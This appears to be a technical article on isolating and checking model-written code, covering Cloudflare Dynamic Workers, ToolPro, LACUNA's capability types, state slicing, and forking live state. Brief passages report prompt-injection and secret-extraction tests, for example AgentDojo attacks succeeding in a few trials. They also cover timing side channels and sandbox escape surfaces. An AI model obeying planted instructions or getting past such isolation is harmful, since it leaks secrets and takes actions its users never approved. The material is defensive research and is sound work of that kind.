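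To test that case, Nakajima made one more fork, using related software that connects other agents to ActiveGraph. The parent run had called an offline stand-in for an outside service, and the fork began after that call. A counter showed that the fork used the recorded answer and didn't call the stand-in again. The test covers only one fork and a stand-in that always gives the same answer, so it doesn't show how forks behave with a real model or payment provider.

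## What Cloudflare Dynamic Workers hand to generated code

An ActiveGraph behavior can use anything its Python process can reach, including the email library. With Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers, a host can start a model-written program with no outside access and pass in the few functions it may call. But some of those functions may change live data while the program is still running, so the host must leave them out to make the program emit-only.

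### One program instead of many tool calls

Cloudflare built Dynamic Workers for a technique it calls Code Mode. An agent normally calls tools one at a time. It might request a list of projects, read the whole list, then request the tasks of the first project. Every result passes through the model, even if the model only copies it into the next call. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) proposes turning the tools into a TypeScript interface (TypeScript is a version of JavaScript with declared data types) and having the model write a short program that uses it. Varda and Pai argue that models are better at this than at calling tools directly because their training data contains a huge amount of real code but few tool calls, most of them contrived.

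Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of what Alice recently wrote in a chat room. The model writes:

```
let history = await env.CHAT_ROOM.getHistory(1000);
return history.filter(msg => msg.author == "alice");
```

The program fetches 1,000 messages, but the model reads only Alice's. According to the same post, converting tools to a TypeScript interface can reduce token use by 81%.

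The declared types help the model write correct calls, but the host doesn't necessarily check calls against them. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference*, the library's basic way of passing in tools doesn't validate the tools' inputs.

### One load, step by step

A Worker is a program on Cloudflare's platform, where it normally runs in a JavaScript isolate. A Dynamic Worker is a Worker whose code another Worker, the host, supplies at run time. The host's side looks like this, adapted from the example by Varda and colleagues:

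```
let worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-03-01",
  mainModule: "agent.js",
  modules: { "agent.js": generatedCode },
  env: { CHAT_ROOM: chatRoom },
  globalOutbound: null
});
let result = await worker.getEntrypoint().run(task);
```

1. The host supplies the generated code as text, and Cloudflare loads it into a new isolate.
2. The `env` line passes in the bindings, which are objects whose methods the program can call. This program gets one, for a chat room.
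3. The `globalOutbound: null` line blocks the network, so any attempt to open a connection raises an error.
4. The host calls the program's `run` function. When the program calls `getHistory`, the call crosses from the isolate to the host, where the real method runs, and the messages come back the same way.
5. The program returns its result, and the host has no further use for the isolate. The next `load` creates a new one.

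The network line is easy to forget. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* developer documentation, a program without it inherits the host's network access, usually to the whole internet.

For code that runs repeatedly, the host can call `get` instead of `load` and give the code an identifier, and Cloudflare may reuse an isolate that already has that identifier. This makes tests less reliable. A function that keeps a running total in a global variable might start from the old total on one call and from zero on the next, whereas a test that uses `load` always starts from zero. The identifier also has to change when the bindings change. If a developer tests a function with a harmless binding and then passes in the live one under the same identifier, Cloudflare may reuse the isolate that has the harmless one. Cloudflare therefore suggests computing the identifier from both the code and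 its configuration.

### Bindings as capabilities

A binding is a capability, a reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The program can't create one by guessing a name or address. It can use a chat room only if the host has given it the binding for that room.

In Cloudflare's example, the host creates a binding for the room #bot-chat with three settings: the room's name, the name the agent posts under, and the chat service's API key (the password that identifies the host to the service). When the program calls `post("Hello!")`, the method runs in the host, which reads the settings, puts the agent's name in front of the message and sends it with the key. The program never receives the settings, so it can't post to another room, post under another name or print the key.

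Varda and Pai conclude that a model "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". This is true of keys that stay in the host, but a method can still return a key by accident, for instance inside a configuration record. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns developers not to expose credentials in tool results.

Some generated code needs to make ordinary web requests, for example because it uses an existing library. The host can intercept each request and add the key before forwarding it. Varda and colleagues prefer bindings because a host that filters web requests has to account for everything each request could do. With a binding, the developer writes only the methods the program should have.

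A developer can make a binding read-only by leaving out every method that writes. The program then reads live data, which may change between two reads in the same run. If the data must stay fixed during a run, the host can put plain data in `env`, and Cloudflare copies that data into the isolate.

### Writes that happen during the run

If a binding has a method that writes, each call to it takes effect immediately. Suppose a model writes this program to refund half the price of every late order (the example is invented):

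```
for (const order of await env.SHOP.lateOrders()) {
  await env.SHOP.refund(order.id, order.payment.amount / 2);
}
```

If the third order has no payment record, the program crashes after the shop has paid the first two refunds. Running it again from the start would pay those two again, unless the `refund` method detects repeats. A program without bugs can also stop halfway, because the host can limit its processor time and Cloudflare raises an error when the program reaches that limit.

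For agents that need approvals, Cloudflare offers a more elaborate version of Code Mode that logs every call. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that a developer can mark a method as requiring approval. When the program reaches such a method, the host records the call and its arguments and stops the program. If a person approves, the host runs the program again from the start in a new isolate. Earlier calls return their recorded results instead of running again, the approved call runs, and the program continues.

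The recorded call resembles a proposed action because it is data that a person can refuse. But the host receives only one call at a time. If the program would make three refunds, the person approves the first without seeing the other two. If they reject the third, the run ends, but the first two refunds have already been paid.

A separate rollback operation can undo earlier calls, latest first, if the developer has written a method to reverse them. In Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime*, the example program creates a note, and the reversing method deletes it. Calls without a reversing method, such as one that sends an email, stay in effect.

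The log can also be incomplete. The host marks a call as "executing" before it starts and as "applied" after recording the result. If the host crashes between paying a refund and recording it, the log still lists the call as "executing". Rollback covers only applied calls, so it would miss this refund.

Cloudflare's host can stop a call when it arrives, whereas some other systems check a program before any of it runs. The developer must decide which calls to stop. Cloudflare warns that "code execution does not replace authorization" and that the host's methods must check permissions before changing anything.

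### A binding that only records proposals

A developer could use the same parts to make the program emit-only. The following sketch is an untested illustration and does not come from Cloudflare. `RpcTarget` is the platform's class for objects whose methods another Worker can call.

```
class Recorder extends RpcTarget {
  #list;
  constructor(list) { super(); this.#list = list; }

  refund(order, amount) {
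    this.#list.push({ action: "refund", order, amount });
  }
}

const proposals = [];
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-10-14",
  mainModule: "agent.js",
  modules: { "agent.js": generatedCode },
  env: { ORDERS: lateOrders },
  globalOutbound: null
});
await worker.getEntrypoint().run(new Recorder(proposals));
checkAndApply(proposals);
```

The program receives a copy of the late orders and a recorder. It still calls `refund`, but the method only adds a proposed refund to a list in the host. If the program crashes on the third order, the error stops the host before it calls `checkAndApply`, and nobody gets a refund. If the program finishes, `checkAndApply` receives all the proposals together, so it can also refuse a list whose total is too high. The list needs a maximum length, because a faulty loop could otherwise fill the host's memory.

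The recorder can't return the result of a real refund. A program that needs the refund's reference number for a message to the customer won't work with the recorder, and a program that checks the shop's balance after a refund will find the balance unchanged. Using the recorder only in tests would therefore create a new difference between testing and production. The developer can avoid this by using the recorder in both and changing only what `checkAndApply` does with the list.

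### The same interface in different sandboxes

In February 2026, Cloudflare rewrote its Code Mode library so that developers could run generated code in sandboxes other than its own. The new Executor interface required a single method:

execute(code, functions) → result, error, logs

Any sandbox with this method can take the same program, offer it functions with the same names, and return the outcome in the same form. An engineer could test a program in one sandbox and run it in another without changing the program or the code that calls the executor.

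The interface doesn't guarantee isolation. Cloudflare lists the blocked network and the time limit as features of its own executor, which uses Dynamic Workers. An executor that ran the code directly inside the host, with full access to the host's files and keys, would also fit the interface.

Time limits can differ too, even between versions of the same executor. The default in Cloudflare's executor was 30 seconds in February and is now 60, so a program that takes 45 seconds would fail under the old default and finish under the new one. According to Cloudflare's current reference, the method also now takes the functions in named groups, and the original form is deprecated.

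### Speed and cost

Varda and colleagues say an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. They say this is about 100 times faster than a typical container and takes 10 to 100 times less memory. These are Cloudflare's own figures for a product it sells, and the post describes no benchmark supporting them.

Since May 26, 2026, Cloudflare has charged $0.002 per day for each distinct Dynamic Worker after the first 1,000 in a month, plus its usual charges for requests and processor time. Each call to `load` counts as a new Worker. A host that runs 10,000 one-off programs a day would pay about $598 over 30 days to create them. If it instead ran one function 10,000 times a day through `get`, under a fixed identifier, it would stay within the free allowance. Reuse is therefore cheaper, but it brings the testing problems described above.

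The host also can't have more than four different Dynamic Workers busy at once during a single request, or ten if it runs in a Durable Object, a type of Cloudflare Worker with its own storage. To compare 20 versions of a function on the same order, it would have to run them in batches.

### How secure the isolation is

Capabilities protect the host only as long as the isolate contains the program. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8, the JavaScript engine that runs these isolates, than in typical hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. They say Cloudflare compensates by installing V8 security fixes within hours and adding a second sandbox around the first.

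*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five other products on the same server. It doesn't cover V8 isolates, so its results provide context for Cloudflare's statements but can't confirm them. Its measures include how many kernel features the code in each sandbox could reach, out of 14 linked to past security flaws, and how many flaws in each product's isolation engine became public in the two years to May 2026.

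| Product and engine | Type | Features reachable, of 14 | Published flaws | Engine version in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 | 3 | Current |
| e2b, with Firecracker | MicroVM | 7 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox, with libkrun | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | Current |
| daytona, with runc | Container | 11 | 4 | Current |
| arrakis, with Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 12 | 2 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |

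gVisor's substitute kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the requests the code would otherwise make to the host's kernel. The e2b row describes the default for customers who run the product themselves.

Seven of the 11 published flaws might have let code affect the host outside its sandbox. These included both of Firecracker's, although Firecracker has the strictest filter on kernel requests of the five. A small attack surface limits which code an attacker can reach, but not how many bugs that code contains. The absence of published flaws in libkrun isn't evidence that it's safe. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public automated bug-hunting program for it, so perhaps nobody has looked closely.

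The largest differences were in patching. Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc almost always released a fix on the day a flaw became public, but products built on them could stay on old versions for more than a year. For example, arrakis missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including fixes for two serious flaws. Cloudflare's promise to patch within hours is therefore important, if it is accurate. Customers of a hosted service often can't check how up to date it is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, for example, could not determine which version of Firecracker e2b's own cloud service uses.

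Their study also assumes that one organization runs untrusted code on its own machines. Cloudflare runs many customers' code on shared machines, so it also has to protect customers from each other, which the study did not test.

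## How ToolPro and LACUNA check the effects of generated code

Cloudflare's host can refuse a generated program's call when it arrives, but by then the program may already have made other changes. ToolPro (June 2026) also checks each call as it arrives, and keeps a record so a program can restart without repeating its changes. LACUNA (May 2026) compiles each piece of generated code before any of it runs and refuses the whole piece if the compiler finds an error.

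### One ToolPro program, from request to result

*Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPro, an alternative to calling a web service step by step. A service offers endpoints, each doing one job, such as fetching an order. An agent that needs ten calls normally sends ten requests, and its model decides what to do next after each answer. With ToolPro, the model writes one program in Rust that makes all the calls and runs on the service's side.

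In one of the test tasks, the agent has to exchange the items in a delivered order and log the old and new items. A program for this could look as follows (simplified, with invented endpoint names):

```
let order = call("get_order", id, READ);
call("set_status", (id, "exchange_requested"), WRITE);
call("replace_items", (id, new_items), WRITE);
call("log_exchange", (id, order.items, new_items), WRITE);
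```

1. On the agent's side, ToolPro makes a few cheap checks, for instance that the program uses the endpoints the task needs.
2. The server rewrites the program into a restricted form, in which all contact with the outside goes through `call` and every call has the label READ or WRITE. It rejects threads, direct network access and other features that this form doesn't allow.
3. The server compiles the result to a WebAssembly module and runs it.
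4. If the program doesn't compile or crashes, ToolPro repairs the faulty lines with the help of the compiler's message or a trace of the run. It then runs the program again from the start.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, ToolPro gives up on the program, and the agent calls the endpoints one at a time.

### What the host does at each call

The module can't open files or network connections, so it can interact with anything outside itself only through `call`, which works like a Cloudflare binding that covers every endpoint. Because all calls pass through this function, the host can log them, send them in the program's order, and compare each call's label with the one the service declared for that endpoint.

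The labels matter most when a program runs a second time. Suppose the exchange program crashes while preparing the log entry, after two completed writes. Simply running it again would repeat both. ToolPro's host keeps a list of completed writes and uses it in the second run:

| Call | First run | Second run, after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| get_order (READ) | The host sends it | The host sends it again |
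| set_status (WRITE) | The host sends it and records the answer | The host returns the recorded answer and sends nothing |
| replace_items (WRITE) | The host sends it and records the answer | The host returns the recorded answer and sends nothing |
| log_exchange (WRITE) | The program crashes before this call | The host sends it and records the answer |

The host treats a write as a repeat if its endpoint and arguments match those of a recorded write. It uses each record only once per run, so a program that deliberately gives a customer two identical credits still gives both.

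A repaired program may also repeat its earlier writes with different arguments or in a different order. For example, a program that refunds half of an order's remaining balance might refund 40 of 80 dollars and then crash. In the second run, it would read a balance of 40 dollars and try to refund 20. This doesn't match the recorded refund, and sending it would refund the customer twice. In such cases, ToolPro stops replaying and lets the agent continue step by step.

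Liu and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the host sends each completed write at most once. The proof doesn't cover what the program reads. In the exchange example, the second run fetches the order again after the first run has replaced the order's items. The published algorithm would then let the program log the new items as both old and new, even though each write happened exactly once. Cloudflare's approval system avoids this error because it returns recorded results for reads as well as writes.

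The proof also doesn't cover writes with an unknown outcome, such as a refund whose confirmation gets lost. Some services accept an idempotency key, a unique code that lets them recognize a repeated request, and ToolPro includes this key in the arguments when one is available.

### When a label is wrong

If the model labels a refund READ but the service has declared the endpoint WRITE, the host finds the mismatch, and the repair step can correct the label. If the service has also wrongly declared the endpoint READ, the host finds no mismatch and would send the refund again in every new run. The Model Context Protocol's readOnlyHint has the same weakness.

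The opposite mistake, where a service declares a query as WRITE, is less dangerous. It can't duplicate a change, but later runs get the query's old answer, so the program may act on outdated data. In the exchange example, this mistake would have helped, because the second run would have received the original items.

ToolPro's writes take effect while the program is running, so it isn't emit-only. If ToolPro stops after the second write, the order keeps its new status and items. A developer could use the same labels to build an emit-only version, where the host answers READ calls and collects WRITE calls without executing them. Like the recorder sketched for Cloudflare, it wouldn't support programs that need the result of a write.

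### What ToolPro saves

Liu and colleagues compared ToolPro with an agent that made the same kinds of calls step by step. Three of the four tasks involved changing customers' orders. The fourth required using two services to upload five documents, sort them by content, write notes where needed and clean up afterward.

| | Step by step | ToolPro |
|---|---|---|
| Order tasks, average time | 30.2 seconds | 17.9 seconds |
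| Order tasks, success rate | 60% | 93% |
| Two-service task, average time | 52.7 seconds | 24.5 seconds |
| Two-service task, success rate | 20% | 80% |

The results are generally averages of only five runs, so the last row probably compares one success in five with four in five.

Whether a program is worth writing depends on the number of calls, N:

time saved = (N − 1) × (network round trip + model's decision time) − time to build the program

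In a test with ten calls that changed notes, the model took 7.5 seconds to write the program and the server took 5.2 seconds to compile it. ToolPro therefore first estimates whether a program would save time, and makes the calls one at a time if it wouldn't. With eight calls and a network delay of 1 millisecond, ToolPro's step-by-step mode was a second faster than a program, but with a delay of one second, the program took 16.5 seconds and the step-by-step mode took 22.5.

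Liu and colleagues also switched off replay for 15 runs of the order tasks. The average time rose from 17.9 to 21.5 seconds, and ToolPro abandoned the program in three runs, compared with none when replay was on. They don't report how many duplicate writes this caused, which would have been the most direct test of the mechanism.

### How LACUNA checks code before it runs

In LACUNA, each agent action is a gap in a larger program. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, use the language Scala, whose compiler checks types. A type says what kind of value a piece of code produces, such as a whole number or a text. The programmer marks a gap like this:

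agent[T](task)

T is the type of the result, and the task is an instruction in plain English. When the running program reaches the gap, a model receives the instruction, the surrounding code and a list of the variables available there. The model writes Scala code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks this code as if the programmer had typed it there. If the compiler finds an error, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to a limit.

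Suppose a variable called balance holds 100, and the programmer asks for code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a whole number. The model writes:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line produces text, so the compiler rejects the code. The balance is still 100, because the first line never ran. If the system had found the error only while running the code, the balance would already be 50, and a second attempt would lower it to 0.

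This protection covers only code the compiler refuses. Accepted code can still fail halfway, for instance when a payment service doesn't respond, and its earlier changes then remain. LACUNA also allows generated code to contain further gaps, which the model fills only when the program reaches them. If the compiler refuses every attempt to fill such a gap, the outer code has already run up to that point, and any changes it made remain.

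### Types that record capabilities

An ordinary type describes a result but not what the code may do to produce it. Scala's experimental capture checking adds this information. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, explain it through TACIT, an earlier system from the same research group. A capability in Scala is an ordinary value, such as an object that can open files, and the type of any other value records which capabilities it holds:

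- `String -> String` is a function from text to text that holds no capabilities. It can't write a file or send anything over the network.
- `String ->{io} String` is a function from text to text that may use the capability `io`.

In the following example, adapted from the LACUNA paper, `withIO` creates a capability for reading files that is valid only inside the braces. The model wrote the code after each arrow that follows `io`:

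```
// Accepted: the result is the file's text
withIO[String] { io => readFile(io, "/etc/hosts") }

// Rejected: the result is a function that still holds io
withIO[String => String] { io => (p: String) => readFile(io, p) }
```

Both snippets use the capability where it is valid, but the rejected one would return a function that could read any file after the permission had ended. That function's type includes `io`, so the compiler reports that `io` would outlive its scope.

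TACIT also uses these types to protect secrets. It wraps confidential text in a container, and generated code can process the contents only with a function that holds no capabilities. The result stays in a container too, so the code can shorten a confidential report but can't send it anywhere or show it to the model that wrote the code.

With the same notation, a programmer could state the emit-only pattern as a type. This is an untested sketch, not an example from either paper:

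```
val propose: (View, Event) -> List[Action] =
  agent("propose refunds for late parcels")
```

If View and Event contain only immutable data, the compiler should reject any function here that does more than compute a list of actions. But the model's code also runs once to create the function, and it could send an email then. The programmer would therefore also have to keep the email tool out of the surrounding code.

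A Scala program can bypass these checks by using reflection, which finds and calls code by name while the program runs, or by starting another program outside Scala. Zhao and colleagues recommend a compiler setting called safe mode, which forbids both. TACIT can allow chosen outside commands, but its type checks don't cover what those commands do.

### What the type checks cost

Zhao and colleagues first ran about 400 cases that combined host code with valid or faulty snippets, and the compiler handled all of them correctly. They then tested LACUNA on 392 simulated customer service conversations from the τ²-bench benchmark, using an agent that called the same tools directly as the baseline.

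| Model | Direct tool calls | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 90.0% solved | 76.0% solved |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 33.2% solved | 29.1% solved |

The 76.0% is 14 percentage points below the baseline, although the paper describes it as "on par". In the retail conversations, the compiler rejected 22.4% of deepseek-v4-flash's snippets, and the model had to rewrite code about seven times per task. For the weaker model, the rejection rate ranged from 3.2% in retail to 89% in telecom, where it rarely got any code to run.

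With LACUNA, deepseek-v4-flash correctly answered 27.1% of 830 difficult research questions. The compiler rejected 8.6% of snippets, and each question needed 0.7 retries on average. The experiment had no baseline with direct tool calls, so it's unclear from this result whether the type checks reduced accuracy.

Typed code sometimes does better than direct tool calls. When Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with three models on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, typed code scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher, and at most 8% of snippets needed a retry. The models and settings differed from those in the LACUNA tests, so the gap between the two systems may have several causes. On a benchmark of real software repairs, TACIT scored 41.7%, slightly below the 43.3% for direct calls.

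The checks are fast. TACIT compiles a typical snippet in under a second once the compiler is running. *What's in the Box* (2025), a paper on the capture checker, reports that the checker accounted for less than 15% of the time it took to compile Scala's standard library. Most of the delay after a refusal comes from asking the model again.

The types protected secrets with both models tested. Odersky and colleagues gave agents a project with secret keys and documents, then tried to extract the secrets through planted instructions and direct requests. With the containers, neither model leaked anything in its 131 trials. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The agents still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the ordinary tasks with the containers.

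### A function that receives one slice of the state

The type of `propose` limits what a function can do, but its view could still contain the whole database. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives a formal rule that limits the inputs too. Each agent has a role r, and its function has this form:

agent_r(slice_r, outside answers) → action

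The slice contains only the fields of the state that the role needs. The outside answers are a sequence of everything else the agent receives, such as model responses, random numbers, the time and people's decisions. The function must return the same action whenever it gets the same slice and answers.

This rule closes several hidden routes:

- **The rest of the state.** If two states differ only in fields outside the slice, the agent proposes the same action in both.
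- **Other agents.** The function has no input for their messages, slices or proposals.
- **Tools.** An agent may not use a tool that reads state outside its slice, because the tool's answer would bring in hidden data.
- **Direct changes.** Asking an agent for a proposal leaves the state as it was.

Agents can still influence each other through the host. If the host accepts one agent's change to a field that another agent can read, the second agent reads the new value the next time it runs. The rule also assumes that outside answers don't depend on the state. A web search that finds the shop's own stock page would break this assumption, as would a model that retains another agent's conversation.

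Sterling's rule describes the function's interface but doesn't enforce it in running software. As with ActiveGraph's behaviors, an engineer would have to add a sandbox or a type check like LACUNA's.

An agent that sees only a small slice of the state also can't make some decisions alone. In Sterling's example, a system has a budget of $100,000. One agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000, and neither sees the other's plans. Each purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it. The host therefore handles one proposal at a time, with access to the full state. It computes the state that the action would produce and accepts the action only if that state satisfies every rule. After the first purchase, it would refuse the second. It logs each decision, along with any rule the action would break.

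Sterling proves that if the starting state satisfies every declared rule, no accepted agent action can lead to a state that breaks one. The evidence consists of these proofs and working code for billing for drug tests and disclosing security flaws. There is no benchmark with success rates or costs. A language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and Sterling reports catching errors in earlier versions.

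### Permitted actions with wrong contents

LACUNA's compiler checks that a refund has the right type and that the code is allowed to propose it, but not that the amount is correct. The earlier refund function, which was written for cents but received dollars, would still compile and propose a refund of 40 cents if the payment and the refund both had a general number type. ToolPro's host would also allow the call, because a refund of any size is labeled WRITE.

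More specific types could catch this error. If the view declares its amount as Dollars and the refund action accepts only Cents, a function that passes one to the other won't compile. LACUNA would check this against the live shop's types, since it compiles the code where the code will run. But if the team behind the live view labels a dollar amount as Cents, the compiler will accept the mistake.

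Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work add conditions to types, such as a range that a number must fall within. Like the refund cap discussed earlier, a range would stop an oversized refund but not the 40-cent one.

Attackers can also misuse an action that the types permit. Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA with AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the text an agent reads. The attacks succeeded in seven of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 with o4-mini. An agent whose task requires sending messages needs that capability, and the compiler can't determine whether a message serves the user or the attacker.

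Even code that holds no capabilities can leak a little information through its running time. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a function that takes longer when a secret has a certain value, so anyone who measures the delay learns something about the secret.

Sterling's host can test amounts only against rules people have written. If a wrong refund breaks none of them, the host records it as approved.

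## Running code on a copy of live state

To find mistakes that no written rule describes, an engineer can run the code on a fork, a separate copy of the live system, and look at the result.

A fork also gives the code real data. On a fork of the live shop, the faulty refund function would have produced a 40-cent refund, which an engineer could have noticed before any customer did.

ActiveGraph forks a run by copying its event log, but most software doesn't keep a complete log. Its state is spread over files, outside databases and the memory of running programs. Three systems from 2026 copy such state at different levels. TimeTravelContainer forks a running program and its memory. Planarian saves an agent's programs and files between tool calls, and can fork from any save. State Twins reads a few figures from a blockchain and copies them into ordinary Python objects.

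### Copy-on-write

The simplest way to fork a program is to duplicate everything it holds. This is slow if the program has 10 GB in memory, and mostly wasted work if the fork changes only a little of it. With copy-on-write, the original and the fork share their data until one of them changes it.

Operating systems divide memory into pages, often of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). Suppose a program uses 1,000 pages and an engineer forks it three times. Full copies would bring the total to 4,000 pages. With copy-on-write, the original and its three forks start by sharing the same 1,000 pages. If the first fork then writes to 10 pages, the second writes to 50, and the third only reads, the system copies 60 pages and the total rises to 1,060.

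total pages = pages at the time of the fork + pages that each fork has changed

Changing one byte copies the whole page, so a program that makes small changes all over its memory loses much of the saving. But each fork copies a page only once, because its later writes go to its own copy.

### Forking a running program

Chip design programs can take minutes to load a design and then keep gigabytes of it in memory. An agent that wants to try six layouts from the same starting point normally has to save its session to disk and load it into a new process for each layout. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a tool from NVIDIA that forks the running session instead.

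Unix systems have long had a fork operation, but it copies only one thread of one process, so a program with several threads may crash or hang in the copy. TimeTravelContainer forks a whole container. It extends gVisor, the substitute kernel in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison, which keeps its records of processes, files and connections in its own memory. TimeTravelContainer can copy these records without administrator rights or changes to the computer's real kernel. A fork goes as follows:

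1. The substitute kernel creates a new branch with its own records of the container's processes, threads, open files and internal network connections.
2. It marks every memory page as shared and blocks direct writes to it.
3. When a program in one branch first writes to a shared page, the processor raises a fault. The substitute kernel copies the page, makes the copy writable and lets the program continue.
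4. When a program first writes to a shared file, the branch gets its own copy of that file. Some file systems can share the unchanged parts, and on others the whole file has to be copied.

Guo and colleagues tested this with Innovus, a commercial program for arranging the parts of a chip. For a design with about 119,000 basic circuit elements, saving the session and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds, and a fork took 1.03 seconds. For a design with 719,000 elements, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. The researchers describe the time a fork takes as largely independent of memory size, but forking took about three times as long for the larger design.

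The table gives total memory in gigabytes, first when all branches were ready and then after each had run checks and three rounds of edits.

| Design and number of branches | Separate sessions, ready | Forks, ready | Separate sessions, after edits | Forks, after edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller design, 2 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Smaller design, 6 | 25.1 | 7.5 | 27.9 | 12.2 |
| Larger design, 2 | 17.1 | 10.6 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
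| Larger design, 6 | 50.1 | 14.0 | 62.4 | 40.9 |

The branches shared fewer pages as they changed more of them, so the saving for six branches of the larger design fell from 72% to 34%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 31% to 72%, but the smallest saving in its results is 24%, for two branches of the larger design.

A second test used KLayout, which checks chip layouts against manufacturing rules. The original agent restarted KLayout for each repair. With forks, it started KLayout once and tried each repair in a new branch. This roughly halved the time on small designs, and on the largest it cut ten rounds of repairs from 23.7 hours to 2.5.

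With forks, one round on that design took 49 seconds, so ten rounds took about eight minutes of the 2.5 hours. Nearly all the rest was the one-time start, which took about as long as one round without forks. An eleventh round would add less than a minute, compared with more than two hours for the original agent.

These tests replayed fixed commands without a model, so the times don't include model inference. Faster forks also don't speed up the work that follows. The agent that uses Innovus spends most of its time waiting for the program to route wires, which takes minutes per attempt.

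*BunshinRL* (2026), a similar system for training agents, briefly freezes the original while it records the processes and takes a file snapshot. One frozen original can then supply several forks, which share its unchanged memory.

### Saving programs and files between tool calls

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, save an agent's surroundings to disk at chosen moments, so that the agent or its user can go back to an earlier one or start a fork from it. They call each save a statepoint. Planarian creates one in these steps:

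1. It waits for the current tool calls to finish and holds back new ones.
2. It freezes the programs in the agent's sandbox.
3. CRIU, an existing tool for saving running programs, writes their memory to disk. The first save is complete, and most later ones contain only the pages that have changed since the save before.
4. The file system, ZFS, takes a snapshot. This copies no file contents, because ZFS keeps the old data when a program later changes a file.
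5. Planarian notes the agent's position in its list of requests to outside services, then lets the programs continue.

The freeze matters because files and memory have to match. If a program wrote a file between steps 3 and 4, the statepoint would combine the new file with the program's memory from before the write.

Planarian forks a sandbox by starting a second one from the saved memory and files while the original keeps running. The files remain copy-on-write, but CRIU rebuilds the memory in full instead of sharing it with the original, which makes forks of large programs slower than in TimeTravelContainer. In a test with 8 GB of data in memory, Planarian took snapshots 74 times faster than a system that saved everything each time, but its forks were only four times faster.

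Linux marks all restored memory as changed, so CRIU normally has to make a complete save after every restore. Planarian resets these marks before the programs resume. In the 8 GB test, this made the first save after a restore 11 times faster than with CRIU's ordinary incremental saves.

Guo, Chen and colleagues recorded agents at work and replayed their tool calls with and without snapshots. The table shows how much longer the tasks took with snapshots.

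| Tasks | Planarian | Complete snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

Planarian's figures are low partly because it can save state while the agent waits for the model's next answer. Complete snapshots benefit from this too. In a search that forked the sandbox to try alternative commands, complete snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but the search as a whole was only 9% slower. A faster model would leave less waiting time for saving state. The evaluation doesn't measure how much memory several forks use together.

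### Copying a blockchain pool into Python

Some state is small enough to copy in full. *State Twins* (Moore, 2026) does this for liquidity pools, which are blockchain programs that hold two currencies and let anyone exchange one for the other. The simplest pools set the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 digital dollars, so the product is 20 million. If the pool charges no fee and a trader adds 25 ether, the pool must then hold 20,000,000 / 125 = 160,000 dollars. The trader receives the other 40,000. Anyone who knows the two amounts and the formula can calculate this without making the trade.

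Moore's Python library, DeFiPy, uses this to compare scenarios:

1. A component called a provider reads the pool's data from the blockchain once, at a fixed block (a batch of transactions that the blockchain adds together).
2. Another component turns the data into a Python object with the pool's formula, which Moore calls a State Twin.
3. For each scenario, Python makes a complete copy of this object.
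4. An analysis function calculates the outcome on the copy, for example the value of an investment after a 30% fall in price.

This method copies the whole object instead of using copy-on-write. The object is so small that copying it adds almost no overhead, and 50 scenarios took well under a second after the first read. Moore gives no timed baseline. A natural one would be a local fork of a blockchain node, which can also try out trades that nobody has made.

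The copy differs slightly from the real pool because the real pool calculates in whole units and rounds down. Moore proves that after n trades, the product of the two currency amounts in the copy differs from the product in the real pool by at most n × B, where B is the largest amount of the first currency that the real pool holds during those trades. For a typical large pool and a few dozen trades, this bound is about one part in ten billion or less. The proof covers only trades without fees in constant-product pools, although such pools usually charge a fee, for example 0.3%.

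### One function for a notebook, a backtest and an agent

The analysis functions in DeFiPy receive the pool object as an argument and don't know where its data came from. The same function can therefore serve three kinds of user:

| User | Source of the pool data | How the function runs |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst in a notebook, an interactive document for code | An invented pool or a live read | The analyst calls it directly |
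| A backtest, which tries a strategy on past data | Reads of past blocks | A loop calls it for each block |
| An agent | The source that the tool server uses | The server calls it and returns the result as JSON |

This arrangement also prevents the kind of unit error in the refund example. Blockchains store amounts as whole numbers of tiny units. The live provider converts these amounts to coins, the unit the invented pools use, so the function always receives the same unit. A new provider that omitted the conversion would bring the error back.

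The data can also differ in which fields are filled in. Live reads include a block number and a time, but invented pools leave these fields empty, so code that relies on them may work on live data and fail on invented pools. The published sketch of the agent server also uses invented pools. In Moore's demonstration, a model checked the health of a pool called eth_dai_v2 and analyzed it correctly, but the pool was an example, so the result is not evidence about the real market.

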